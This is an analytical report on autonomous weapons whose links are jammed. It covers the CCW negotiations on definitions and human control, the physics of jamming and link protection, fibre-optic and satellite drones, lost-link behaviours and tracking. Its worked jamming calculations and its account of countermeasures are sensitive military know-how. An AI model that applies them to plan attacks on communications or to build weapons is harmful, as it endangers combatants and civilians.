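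The CCW definition depends on what a weapon can do. A United Nations transcript shows that, before the group adopted this paragraph, in den Bosch put on record that the definition does not depend on a system's primary function or the purpose for which engineers designed it. The group had considered proposals to use such criteria and did not adopt them. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, the designers' intention can decide whether a weapon needs senior review. A drone whose tracker can jump to the wrong vehicle after the link fails arguably meets the CCW definition, even if nobody intended that.

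The chair also explained when a human choice of target takes a weapon out of the definition. If the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, the weapon is apparently not selecting targets itself. If they have chosen only a category and left the weapon to select targets within it, the definition still covers the weapon. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction between choosing a particular formation of tanks and choosing a model of tank.

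A drone that, after losing its link, can only continue to the launcher its operator marked would seem to fall outside the definition, and so outside the report's provisions on human control, even though nobody approved its strike or can cancel it. If the drone could look for another launcher, it would seem to fall inside the definition whether or not it ever lost its link.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the definition a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which limited the definition to parts that a weapon needs to work. The final text requires only that they operate together. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, one part may find the target, another check it and a third attack it, and these roles can change with circumstances. It may therefore be impossible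 to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Jamming could make this worse, because a network that loses a sensor or control station may pass its job to another.

In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old and avoided terms they might understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. On a literal reading, ordinary sensors could count as parts of a weapon merely because they can send it data, and states might then have to include them in legal reviews.

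#### Human judgement and control

Until late in the talks, the main phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appeared in the 18 December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025). By the end, the chair and delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment", without the reference to context. The omission makes only a modest difference because the requirement still has a limited purpose. According to in den Bosch's summary, states need control and human judgement to ensure that they comply with the law that applies in armed conflict.

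Human control is thus a means of obeying the law. If a commander can obey the law by choosing the target, checking the area and setting limits before launch, the requirement for human control does not itself call for a person to stay in contact with the weapon afterwards. Austria takes a stricter view, and its delegate said at the September preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons.

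Campaigners and other observers had pressed for the stricter view in January. Acheson (2026) recorded in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some wanted the text to require human judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions at all times, and that one delegation wanted to ban weapons that do not allow for it. Such a ban would have raised the question of lost links directly, since any remotely controlled weapon can lose contact with its operator.

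#### Limits of time and area

The experts had agreed in their 2023 report that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. On 3 September 2026, in den Bosch presented a nearly final draft and said one of its provisions on human control was essentially in line with the 2023 language, with clarifications to make it workable. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is also an automatic transcript.

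The German parliament's research paper *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) explains that such limits also form half of the "two-tier" approach under discussion in the CCW. This approach would ban autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the law of war, and restrict the targets, area, duration and scale of the rest.

Limits suit jammed weapons better than supervision does, because software can enforce them without a link. A drone with a clock can stop after an hour, and it can stay inside a marked area unless spoofing misleads it about its position. How much the limits protect civilians depends on their size, and the 2023 wording contains no numbers. It also depends on where the weapon is used, since an hour over a village puts more civilians at risk than an hour over empty sea.

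#### The ability to intervene

An ability to intervene could mean that a person can stop a weapon during an attack, or that the weapon needs a person's permission before it changes its mission. The December draft dealt with the second meaning, and under it states were to ensure that a weapon's mission parameters could not change "significantly" without human intervention. Some observers worried about that word, which would leave room for smaller changes. The chair later settled on "material" for such qualifiers throughout the text because he found words like "substantially" too vague.

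Türkiye put its interpretation of the report on record hours before the group adopted it. Its delegate said the report did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. That statement does not bind the other 127 governments, but the chair's summary of the agreed text does not require a live link until impact either.

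On Türkiye's reading, a jammed drone may continue to its target if the commander authorised that in advance. If the launcher has moved, the drone may not extend its search by ten kilometres, because that would change the mission and no human can be reached to approve it. This resembles the Pentagon's requirement that a weapon stop or get further input from its operator.

#### What the text lost

The day before the report was adopted, In den Bosch deleted a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons. In the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. Some delegations objected to "shall" because it is treaty language, and In den Bosch thought "should" might weaken existing obligations, so he left the matter to future negotiations.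 Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the report.

Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, likewise describes a text that lost wording on human control and protection after three years of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as understating states' progress but good enough to start negotiations.

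Even the strongest wording left in the report may add little new law. Türkiye said it understood "must" in the report to reflect obligations that states already had, and that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. The experts only recommended that the CCW's members consider and endorse the text, without prejudice to later discussions.

### The Review Conference

The CCW's members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026. It was due to end on 20 November but ran through the following night. The experts' mandate was expiring, so the conference had to decide what would happen next. It ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

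A clear majority of states had initially backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol that would finish by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama instead led a push for a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting.

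Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its delegates reportedly said later that they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Supporters of a treaty then made one concession after another. Løvold, who favours a treaty and writes a newsletter on the laws of war, followed the changes:

| Stage | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
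| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The version from two in the morning left open whether the instrument would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and that the talks will continue until 2028.

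Accounts differ on who was to blame for the failure. Stanciuc blames Russia, which made the decisive objections on the last night. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and Løvold also blame the United States. Løvold describes both countries gradually weakening the text, as they had the experts' report in September. These accounts are compatible, since the United States could have spent days weakening the text without making the final objections. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, adds Israel to the opponents of a binding treaty. This source is a brief news item, but its claim is consistent with Israel's vote against the General Assembly resolution a year earlier.

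Other governments had taken less definite positions before the conference. Türkiye said in September that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. China hoped for "consensus-based negotiations" on a mandate for the next stage of work, which falls short of calling for a treaty. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate with broad support and did not say whether it should lead to binding rules. France regarded the experts' text as a compilation of elements that could later form an instrument.

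The new mandate gives supporters of a treaty two more years of talks, but states can still veto one. Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Løvold thinks they will now have to. Russia said in September that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. It would probably stay away, and the United States might too. A treaty made without them could contain a much clearer rule on human control, including after a link fails, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

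## How does jamming cut an operator off, and what keeps a link working?

A drone's receiver picks up both the operator's signal and the jammer's noise. Whether it can still decode the commands depends mainly on how strong each is when it reaches the drone, so a weak jammer nearby can drown out a distant controller.

Jamming affects receivers, not transmitters. The drone receives the commands, and the operator's ground station receives the video. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, an extract from an electronic warfare textbook, explains that a jammer must therefore reach the ground station to block the video. A jammer beside the target is close to the drone at the end of an attack but may be 15 kilometres from the operator, perhaps with a hill between them. It may then block the commands but not the video, so the operator can watch the last seconds of the attack but not cancel it.

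### The jamming-to-signal ratio

Engineers compare the two strengths using the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S. For a drone in open air with a clear line to both transmitters, it is:

J/S = (Pj·Gj / Ps·Gs) · (ds/dj)²

- J and S are the power of the jamming and of the operator's signal when they reach the drone
- Pj and Ps are the power that the jammer and the controller transmit
- Gj and Gs are the gains of their antennas, meaning how strongly each one concentrates power in the drone's direction
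- dj and ds are the distances from the jammer and the controller to the drone

The formula squares the distances because a radio signal spreads out as it travels, so at twice the distance only a quarter of the power arrives. It assumes the jammer puts all its power into the channel the drone is using and the drone's antenna receives equally well from both directions. RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power* gives a longer version without the second assumption.

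Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its 1-watt controller and 1 kilometre from a 10-watt jammer, and the antennas are equal. The jammer is ten times as powerful and a tenth as far away, so J/S is 10 × 10², or 1,000. Engineers usually express this ratio in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 1,000 is 30 dB.

A link that tolerates 10 dB works as long as the jamming is no more than ten times as strong as the signal. The jamming here is stronger than that, so the link fails. If the controller stays 10 kilometres from the drone, the link returns only once the jammer is at least 10 kilometres from the drone too.

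The operator can also restore the link by moving closer to the weapon, which specialists call "burning through" the jamming. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, calculates how close two radios on the ground must be if they start 3 kilometres apart, with a jammer 4 kilometres from one of them. They have to come within about 2.5 kilometres of each other before the signal is as strong as the jamming, or within 1.9 kilometres if the jammer moves a kilometre closer.

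A jammer's closeness to the drone matters even more near the ground. Warrington uses a standard model that accounts for ground reflections, in which received power falls with the fourth power of distance rather than the square. In the drone example, that would raise J/S from 1,000 to 100,000. The square law suits a drone flying high. As the drone descends to strike, the operator's signal is likely to start weakening at the faster rate before the jammer's does, because it travels farther.

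### Why links fail near the target

Defenders tend to put jammers near the things they want to protect. If the rocket launcher in the earlier example had a 10-watt jammer beside it, and the operator had a 1-watt controller 15 kilometres away, the link would fail when the drone was halfway there, with 7.5 kilometres and just over four minutes left to fly. The operator in that example saw the launcher only when the drone was four kilometres from it, and so would have lost control before choosing a target.

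Even a jammer of about a quarter of a watt would cut the link two kilometres from the launcher, when the operator had chosen the target but not yet approved the strike. Real distances vary with terrain, antennas and the type of radio. Generally, though, the operator's signal gets weaker and the jamming gets stronger as the drone approaches, so the link tends to fail when the only decisions left are whether to strike and whether to cancel.

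### Ways to protect a radio link

Three common methods each change a different part of the ratio. The table applies them to the first example, with a 10-watt jammer and a 1-watt controller 10 kilometres from the drone.

| Protection | What changes | The link fails once the jammer is closer than |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 10 km |
| A directional antenna on the controller, with ten times the gain | Gs rises tenfold | 3.2 km |
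| A 1-watt relay drone, 2 km from the attacking drone | ds falls to 2 km | 2 km |
| Hopping over 100 channels, all of which the jammer has to cover | Only a hundredth of Pj reaches the channel in use | 1 km |

With frequency hopping, the controller and the drone change channels many times a second, in an order the enemy does not know. Other forms of spread spectrum spread the signal thinly over a wide band, and the receiver uses a shared code to put it back together. To block all the data, a jammer must cover the whole band at once, which takes immense power, according to *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communications security. The jammer can instead sweep quickly from one frequency to the next, but some data will get through.

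Jammers designed around a particular radio are more effective than sweeping jammers. The survey describes one that recognised how two commercial remote-control systems sent their data. At the same power, it worked at 2.4 times the distance of a sweeping jammer against one system and 5.7 times against the other. Frequency hopping protects commands better than video, because video already fills a wide band and leaves less room to hop. Under heavy jamming, the operator may therefore still be able to send commands but have no live video.

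Engineers in Ukraine have also moved drones to new frequencies. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, describes a shift from two main radio bands in 2023 to a range of roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Jammers along the front do not cover all of that range, though both sides keep adapting.

A directional antenna concentrates the controller's power on the drone, but someone or something must keep it aimed. A directional antenna mounted on the drone can face backwards and pick up less noise from ahead, but it adds weight and is hard to keep steady while the drone manoeuvres. A Ukrainian operator told Molloy that better antennas and signal boosters let a commercial drone with a normal range of 3 kilometres fly 15 kilometres out and back, if nobody jams it.

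A relay drone receives the operator's commands and retransmits them from closer to the target. It can also fly high enough that hills don't block the signal. But the enemy can shoot it down, and a relay close enough to help is probably within the jammer's range too. The relay's link to the operator then needs a different frequency or a better antenna.

Forces can also destroy the jammer, which gives away its position by transmitting. Another of Molloy's interviewees described sending one drone to find and hit the jamming station before the rest followed.

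### Satellite links

With a satellite link, the operator can be anywhere, and hills between the operator and the drone don't block the signal. The drone's antenna points upwards, so it picks up less noise from jammers on the ground. Ukraine has put terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's network of thousands of low-orbiting satellites, on some of its attack drones.

Satellite links can also be jammed, though less easily. *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine's drones*, a Reuters report published in the South China Morning Post in July 2026, describes Russia developing ways to counter Ukraine's medium-range strikes.

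The company that runs the network can also cut the link. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their satellite connections at speeds above 160 km/h. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) says that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later. According to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), SpaceX imposed the restrictions without warning at the White House's request. NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian corps cancelled some drone missions.

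The drone in the rocket-launcher example flies at 108 kilometres per hour. It would probably have kept its link on the first day and lost it on the second, without any enemy jamming. A government that promises a human decision over such a link is relying on a company, and possibly another government, to keep it open.

### Fibre-optic drones

Radio jamming can't cut the link to a fibre-optic drone, because commands and video travel along a hair-thin glass fibre that unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. The operator can keep a clear picture until impact, even behind hills and inside buildings where a radio link would fail. This makes the drone the best counterexample to the argument that jamming leaves militaries no choice but autonomy. It is limited by its range, weight, price and cable.

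Typical fibre-optic drones flew 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). By mid-2026, Molloy had found reports of flights of 40 to 50 kilometres and of Russian work on reaching 65. In November, Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) reported that a Chinese company now sells reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia. The sale of these reels does not show that a drone can carry one that far with a useful warhead.

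The spool takes up weight that could go to explosives or batteries. Ukrainska Pravda puts a spool at more than a kilogram, and The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026) says the canister can weigh up to 5 kilograms. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV*, describes a small drone that, by its maker's figures, carries one kilogram over six kilometres of fibre.

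Fibre has become much more expensive, partly because AI data centres need the same material. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports a rise from $4–5 per kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30 in early 2026. At $20, the fibre for a 35-kilometre flight costs $700, more than a Starlink terminal. 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost* reports a smaller rise, from $2.33 to $5.83. The prices may be for different grades of fibre or different buyers. The 100-kilometre reel that Safronov describes costs about $4,515, or $45 per kilometre, although that is the price of a finished reel.

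Estimates of how many drones use fibre also vary widely:

| Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | At most 15% | All Ukrainian drones along the front |
| May 2026 | "Not as much as it used to be" | The impression of a member of one Ukrainian unit |
| September 2026 | 70%, up from about a fifth | Drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses |

The first estimate comes from an official quoted by Ukrainska Pravda, the second from DroneXL (2026) and the third from Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). They can all be true, since price and supply differ between units. Deliveries suggest that the use of fibre-optic drones is growing. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that Ukraine's military received 374,000 of them through its procurement agency in 2025. By April 2026 it had received more than 92% as many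 again. But Ukrainian companies made about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, by Molloy's count, so the 374,000 would be about 8% of them. Units also buy fibre-optic drones themselves, which would raise the share.

Russia may rely on fibre more heavily. One Ukrainian pilot told Ukrainska Pravda that Russian forces had "almost completely switched" to it, though this is his impression from one part of the front. In November, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported that Russia was also using more winged drones controlled through fibre.

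A fibre-optic drone still needs a lost-link behaviour because its cable can break, which ends the operator's control just as jamming does. Braszko (2025) writes in *Fiber Optic Drones*, a US Army publication, that a fast drone can trail its cable even through forest without tangling it, but may cut it with its own propeller or snag it by circling an object. Molloy's interviewees described more trouble in the woods of Kursk, where Russian pilots flew slowly to protect their cables and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. Ukrainian units have also received defective cable spools.

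### Longer distances and the western Pacific

Most front-line drones in Ukraine fly a few tens of kilometres from their operators. In a war over Taiwan, many weapons would have to fly much further. Guam, which has major American bases, is more than 2,500 kilometres from Taiwan. Even a 100-kilometre reel of optical fibre would be too short to reach across the Taiwan Strait.

A direct radio link fails at these distances even if nobody jams it, because the Earth's curve blocks the signal. An operator whose antenna is 10 metres above the sea can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from at most about 54 kilometres away. A relay aircraft at 10,000 metres could reach the same drone from about 450 kilometres, but at that height it is easy to see on radar, and it may have to fly within range of enemy missiles. Long-range weapons therefore depend heavily on satellites.

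Chinese researchers used a simulation to estimate how many jammers China would need to block Starlink over an area the size of Taiwan. It would need at least 935 synchronised jammers on drones, balloons or aircraft, or about 2,000 if it used weaker ones, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The researchers came from Zhejiang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Silencing Starlink over Taiwan would be a massive military challenge*.

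The numbers suggest that jamming a large satellite network over a whole island would take a great many jammers, even without counting spares for those that fail. They are a weaker guide to how hard it is to cut off a single weapon, because a defender may need to block the signal only around a few ships or bases. An enemy could also attack satellites or ground stations.

A long flight also gives the target more time to move. A missile flying at 900 kilometres per hour takes over an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, and a ship at 30 knots can travel about 60 kilometres in that time. The link may have to carry the target's new position as well as any command to cancel. In Ukraine, an operator who loses a cheap drone can often send another a few minutes later, but a force with few long-range missiles has a stronger reason to let one continue after its link is lost.

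Fibre supplies could also be a problem, even for shorter-range drones. China has more than 60% of the world's capacity to make optical fibre, according to *俄烏戰爭光纖無人機發展受矚 俄中合作增威脅* (2026), a report from Taiwan's news agency, CNA. Taiwan and its partners could not count on buying Chinese fibre during a war with China.

### Radio silence

Commanders sometimes cut their own forces' links by ordering radio silence, which navies call emission control, because any radio transmission can reveal where it came from. Receivers in two places can each measure the signal's direction, and the source lies where the two lines cross. An enemy can then shell a drone operator's position or fire missiles at a ship.

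A ship may stay silent after launching a missile because a radio transmission could reveal its position and get it sunk. The ship then can't send the missile a new target or tell it to abandon the attack. The missile is as cut off from its operators as it would be under jamming, although the radio may work perfectly and this is not, strictly speaking, communications denial.

A missile keeping radio silence can still receive signals without revealing itself, so a commander at a distant headquarters could decide to cancel the strike after launch and send the command by satellite. But the missile would have to transmit to send back a picture or confirm that it had received the command. The commander would therefore need another source of information, such as a reconnaissance aircraft, to make the decision, and would not know whether the command had arrived.

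Narrow beams and spread spectrum make transmissions harder to detect, but do not remove the risk. Fibre-optic drones give off very little radio energy, although Braszko warns that several cables leading back to the same place can give away the operator. Long-range weapons have no such cable, so a commander who orders radio silence knows before launch that the missile may have to finish its flight on onboard guidance alone.

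## What can a weapon do once its link is lost?

A weapon that loses its link follows instructions it received earlier. Manufacturers usually offer several lost-link behaviours, and the user picks one before the flight or accepts the default.

Drone manuals treat the response to a lost link as a routine setting. One drone from Skydio, an American company, tries to reconnect for a period the operator can adjust. Meanwhile it hovers if a pilot was flying it by hand, or continues any automatic task, and then begins its return. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual page for a tactical drone, lists stopping the motors as an option, but the default is to continue the planned mission, because users expect to lose contact when they turn on the drone's "stealth switch". For larger remotely piloted aircraft, CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a guide for pilots, recommends planning a route,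 places to circle, and points where the aircraft can end its flight if nobody can recover it.

On an armed drone, the same kind of setting determines whether an attack goes ahead.

### Seven lost-link behaviours

The table starts with the behaviour that leaves least to the machine.

| Behaviour | What people have decided | What the machine decides | What the military loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort or disarm | Not to attack without a link | Whether the link has gone | The attack, and often the weapon |
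| Return | Not to attack without a link, and the way home | How to follow the route | The attack, and perhaps the secrecy of the launch site |
| Loiter until contact resumes | Where to wait and for how long | Whether the link is back | Time and battery power, while the target may leave |
| Fly to fixed coordinates | The exact place to hit | How to get there | Any target that has moved |
| Continue to a locked target | The object to hit | Where that object is now | A target that hides successfully |
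| Strike a member of a selected group | The group, such as one column of vehicles | Which member to hit | The choice of the most valuable member |
| Search an area for a class of target | The class, the area and the time | Whether an object belongs to the class, and which one to hit | Weapons wasted on decoys and wrecks, and perhaps friendly vehicles |

If the weapon aborts, returns or loiters when it loses its link, jamming protects whatever is next to the jammer. Loitering wastes the least if the interruption is short. The latest Switchblade 600 can stay in the air for more than 50 minutes, according to *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025), a datasheet from its maker, AeroVironment. But if a jammer beside the target cut the link, a drone that backs away until the link returns will probably lose it again at about the same distance on its next approach.

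The other four behaviours let the attack continue when nobody can cancel it. Those further down the table are not necessarily more dangerous. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives cruise missiles and satellite-guided bombs as examples of weapons that can fly to fixed coordinates without any ability to select a target. Such a weapon leaves almost no decisions to the machine, but it will hit whatever is at those coordinates. If the rocket launcher in the earlier example drove off and a tractor parked in its place, the weapon would hit the tractor, whereas a drone tracking the launcher would follow it.

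### Navigation, tracking and recognition

These behaviours depend on three different functions. One is navigation, in which software estimates where the weapon is. Without satellites, it can work out the weapon's movements from onboard motion sensors, or compare the ground below with stored maps and pictures. Motion sensors need no outside signal, but their errors accumulate. Comparing pictures can correct those errors, though it works badly over open water or in fog. With navigation alone, a weapon can return, loiter or fly to coordinates without being able to recognise a target.

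Image tracking starts when someone marks an object on the screen. In each new picture, the software looks for whatever most resembles that object, usually close to where it last appeared. It doesn't need to identify the object as a launcher, and could follow something else just as well. *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a page from the thermal camera maker Teledyne FLIR, describes traditional systems as committing the drone to the marked target until the drone hits it or the tracker loses it.

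Recognition software compares what a sensor detects with examples or stored descriptions of a class of target. It can find a launcher that nobody has pointed out. But a match shows only that an object looks like a launcher, not that it is the one in the reconnaissance photograph, that it still works or that it belongs to the enemy.

How reliably a weapon identifies its targets depends on its sensor. Sari points out that a weapon that recognises hostile radars by their signals uses the feature that defines that class of target. Camera-based software relies on learned visual features, which may be a poor guide to whether a vehicle is a military target. A fully autonomous weapon that hunts radars may therefore identify its targets more reliably than a newer drone looking for military lorries.

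### From following a target to choosing one

Terminal guidance is an old technology. American weapons have had some autonomous functions since the 1940s, according to BAE Systems' *What is autonomous engagement*.

The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy both home in on radar signals. An aircrew normally fires the HARM at a particular radar that someone has already found, and the missile follows that radar's signal. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* puts its flight time at about 4.5 minutes and its range at about 55 miles. The Harpy chooses its own target, and it can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles.

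The Harpy flies to an area chosen before launch and circles there. It compares any radar signal it detects with a library of enemy systems, then dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Its manufacturer, IAI, advertises that users can launch it without knowing where the target is, and describes the weapon as "fully autonomous" in its brochure, *HARPY* (2025).

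Whether a missile homes or searches depends partly on its settings, and the same seeker may do both. Sari notes that a homing missile starts to resemble the Harpy if its users widen the release settings until the seeker is allowed to accept any target of a given class within a search area.

IAI gave operators more control over the Harpy's successors. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* describes a larger version with a camera and a satellite link, which allow an operator to select targets throughout a six-hour flight. Janes quotes IAI as promising control "up to the last moment" with the smaller Mini Harpy, including the ability to stop an attack. That control depends on a working link, so users have to decide what the weapon should do when the link fails.

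A person originally chose every target for the Switchblade 600. Just Security reports that earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. If the link in the rocket-launcher example had failed at five kilometres, before the operator marked the launcher, a weapon with this function would have had no target to pursue. In Warrior Maven's *Tank destroying Switchblade drone now more lethal multi domain*, an AeroVironment representative said that the Switchblade "does need a radio link" and that the company had been updating its links in response to the war in Ukraine.

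The current Block 2 version has more capable software, which AeroVironment advertises can "autonomously detect and classify" moving or stationary vehicles, aircraft and ships. Operators still have a "tap-to-target" control and can call off an attack and try again. The company does not specify in the datasheet what the weapon does if it loses its link after recognising a vehicle but before anyone taps on it.

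A weapon like this can already find possible targets, follow one and steer towards it. To choose targets itself, it would only need its recognition software to mark the target when no operator can. That change might take little new code, but making it reliable would take a great deal of testing. The Pentagon would also then class the weapon as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, and autonomous weapons generally require approval from senior officials.

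Rafael, another Israeli manufacturer, has left part of this choice to its customers. According to Sari, a pilot using the company's SPICE-250 guided bomb selects a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb, which then uses recognition software to find it. In 2019 Rafael reportedly said that whether a bomb could attack something else if it couldn't find its assigned target depended on the user's policy and rules of engagement. The company might add automatic selection of a second target in a later upgrade.

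### When the tracker loses its target

When a locked target disappears behind smoke, trees or a building, the tracker can use the target's last speed and direction to estimate where it should reappear. This works well for a second or two, but a driver who sees a drone coming is likely to turn or stop.

If a vehicle can travel at speed *v* in any direction, then after *t* seconds it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(*vt*)². At 40 kilometres per hour, that is about one hectare after five seconds and 35 hectares after 30 seconds. Roads and obstacles reduce the area, but a gap six times as long still leaves up to 36 times as much ground to search, and more vehicles that could be mistaken for the target.

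If a lorry reappears after one second, in the expected place and with the same damaged door, the software can reasonably treat it as the same lorry. But if three identical lorries are parked behind the trees after 30 seconds, the software may be unable to tell which one the operator marked. Recognising all three as lorries would not help, and choosing one at random would be right a third of the time.

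The operator chose a particular object, not just any object that fits the same description. A weapon that loses its target and finds it again is still carrying out the operator's choice if there is good evidence that it has found the same object. If the software accepts anything of the same type, it has selected a new target, even if its designers call this "re-acquisition". The lost-communications clause that the Pentagon dropped in 2023 depended on this distinction.

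Military practice supports treating a break in tracking as important. Sari explains that in attacks on fleeting targets, continuous tracking keeps the original identification valid until the strike. He cites the Norwegian military manual, which requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again.

Designers could let a tracker resume only if the gap was very short, the object reappeared close to its expected position, and no similar object was nearby. This would help keep the weapon on the target its operator chose, but the weapon would miss some targets that a less strict tracker would have found. An enemy could also exploit this rule by parking similar vehicles together.

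### When the signal comes back

The link may also return briefly. Burak Oktenli, a researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, describes a weapon that correctly restricts itself after losing its link and satellite navigation. If it regains full permission to attack as soon as one reading improves, an enemy could use short bursts of jamming to make it alternate between attacking and holding fire.

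Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The weapon should lose permission as soon as a necessary condition fails, and regain it only after lasting evidence, confirmation from an independent source or new input from the operator. One clear picture should not cancel out 30 seconds of bad ones, and an old approval should not carry over if the track has changed since the operator gave it.

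One objection is that enemies will protect their forces by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies that leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged does not defeat jamming, and that a weapon that may not attack can still navigate, observe, follow a target or go home. This only partly answers the objection, because the target survives for now, and a commander who badly needs to destroy it may not accept that.

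### Limits set before launch

Before releasing a weapon, commanders can also restrict what it may do. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS would have had states limit target types, time, area and the number of engagements, and ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The "or" would have let a state rely on deactivation by radio command alone, and a jammed weapon would not receive that command.

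Losing satellite navigation as well affects each limit differently.

An area limit is affected most, because errors in the drone's estimated position grow over time. If a drone misjudges its speed by one metre per second, its estimated position will be wrong by 60 metres after a minute and 600 metres after ten. One remedy is to shrink the permitted area as the uncertainty grows. With a possible error of 600 metres, the radius of a circular area would shrink from two kilometres to 1.4, which roughly halves the area. Spoofing is harder to deal with, because it may give the drone a precise but wrong position. AeroVironment fits the Block 2 with a receiver for M-Code, an encrypted military GPS signal that is harder to fake, although strong enough jamming can still block it.

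A time limit is more robust because an onboard timer needs no signal, although a drone that sets its clock from satellites could still be spoofed. But a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in ten minutes, so a ten-minute limit does little to keep it near the intended target.

A weapon can also apply limits on the type of target without satellites, but these limits often make sense only in a particular place. A commander may have good reason to think that every lorry on a certain track belongs to the enemy. If a drone sent there drifts two kilometres to a public road, its recognition software may work perfectly and still pick out a civilian lorry.

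A limit on the number of engagements matters only for a group of loitering munitions, since each one can attack only once. If a commander releases twenty but permits only five strikes, the munitions need to communicate to keep count. When jamming cuts the links between them, each one could still attack after the group has reached its limit. Before launch, the commander can prevent this by enabling only five of them to attack, but then the attack fails if the enemy shoots those five down.

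Automatic shutdown is only as reliable as its trigger. A timer will probably work, but a boundary check can fail for the same reasons as the area limit. Designers can also have the weapon shut down when its position becomes too uncertain, which protects against drift but not against convincing spoofing. Even a successful shutdown can be dangerous if the weapon is off course, because it may come down on a village instead of the empty field its users planned for.

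## What has happened in wars where links were jammed?

Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones along the whole front, and both have fielded drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their operator. Plenty of evidence shows drones doing this against targets that a person had already chosen. The evidence that drones have chosen their own targets is limited to a handful of reported cases, most of which rest on one source or one side's account.

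### How many drones miss

The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian jamming a major cause. More recent sources tend to give hit rates instead.

Many of those hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, who interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Front-line operators said only about 10 to 15% of missions by small, cheap attack drones succeed. Highly skilled pilots usually succeed in 30 to 50% of theirs.

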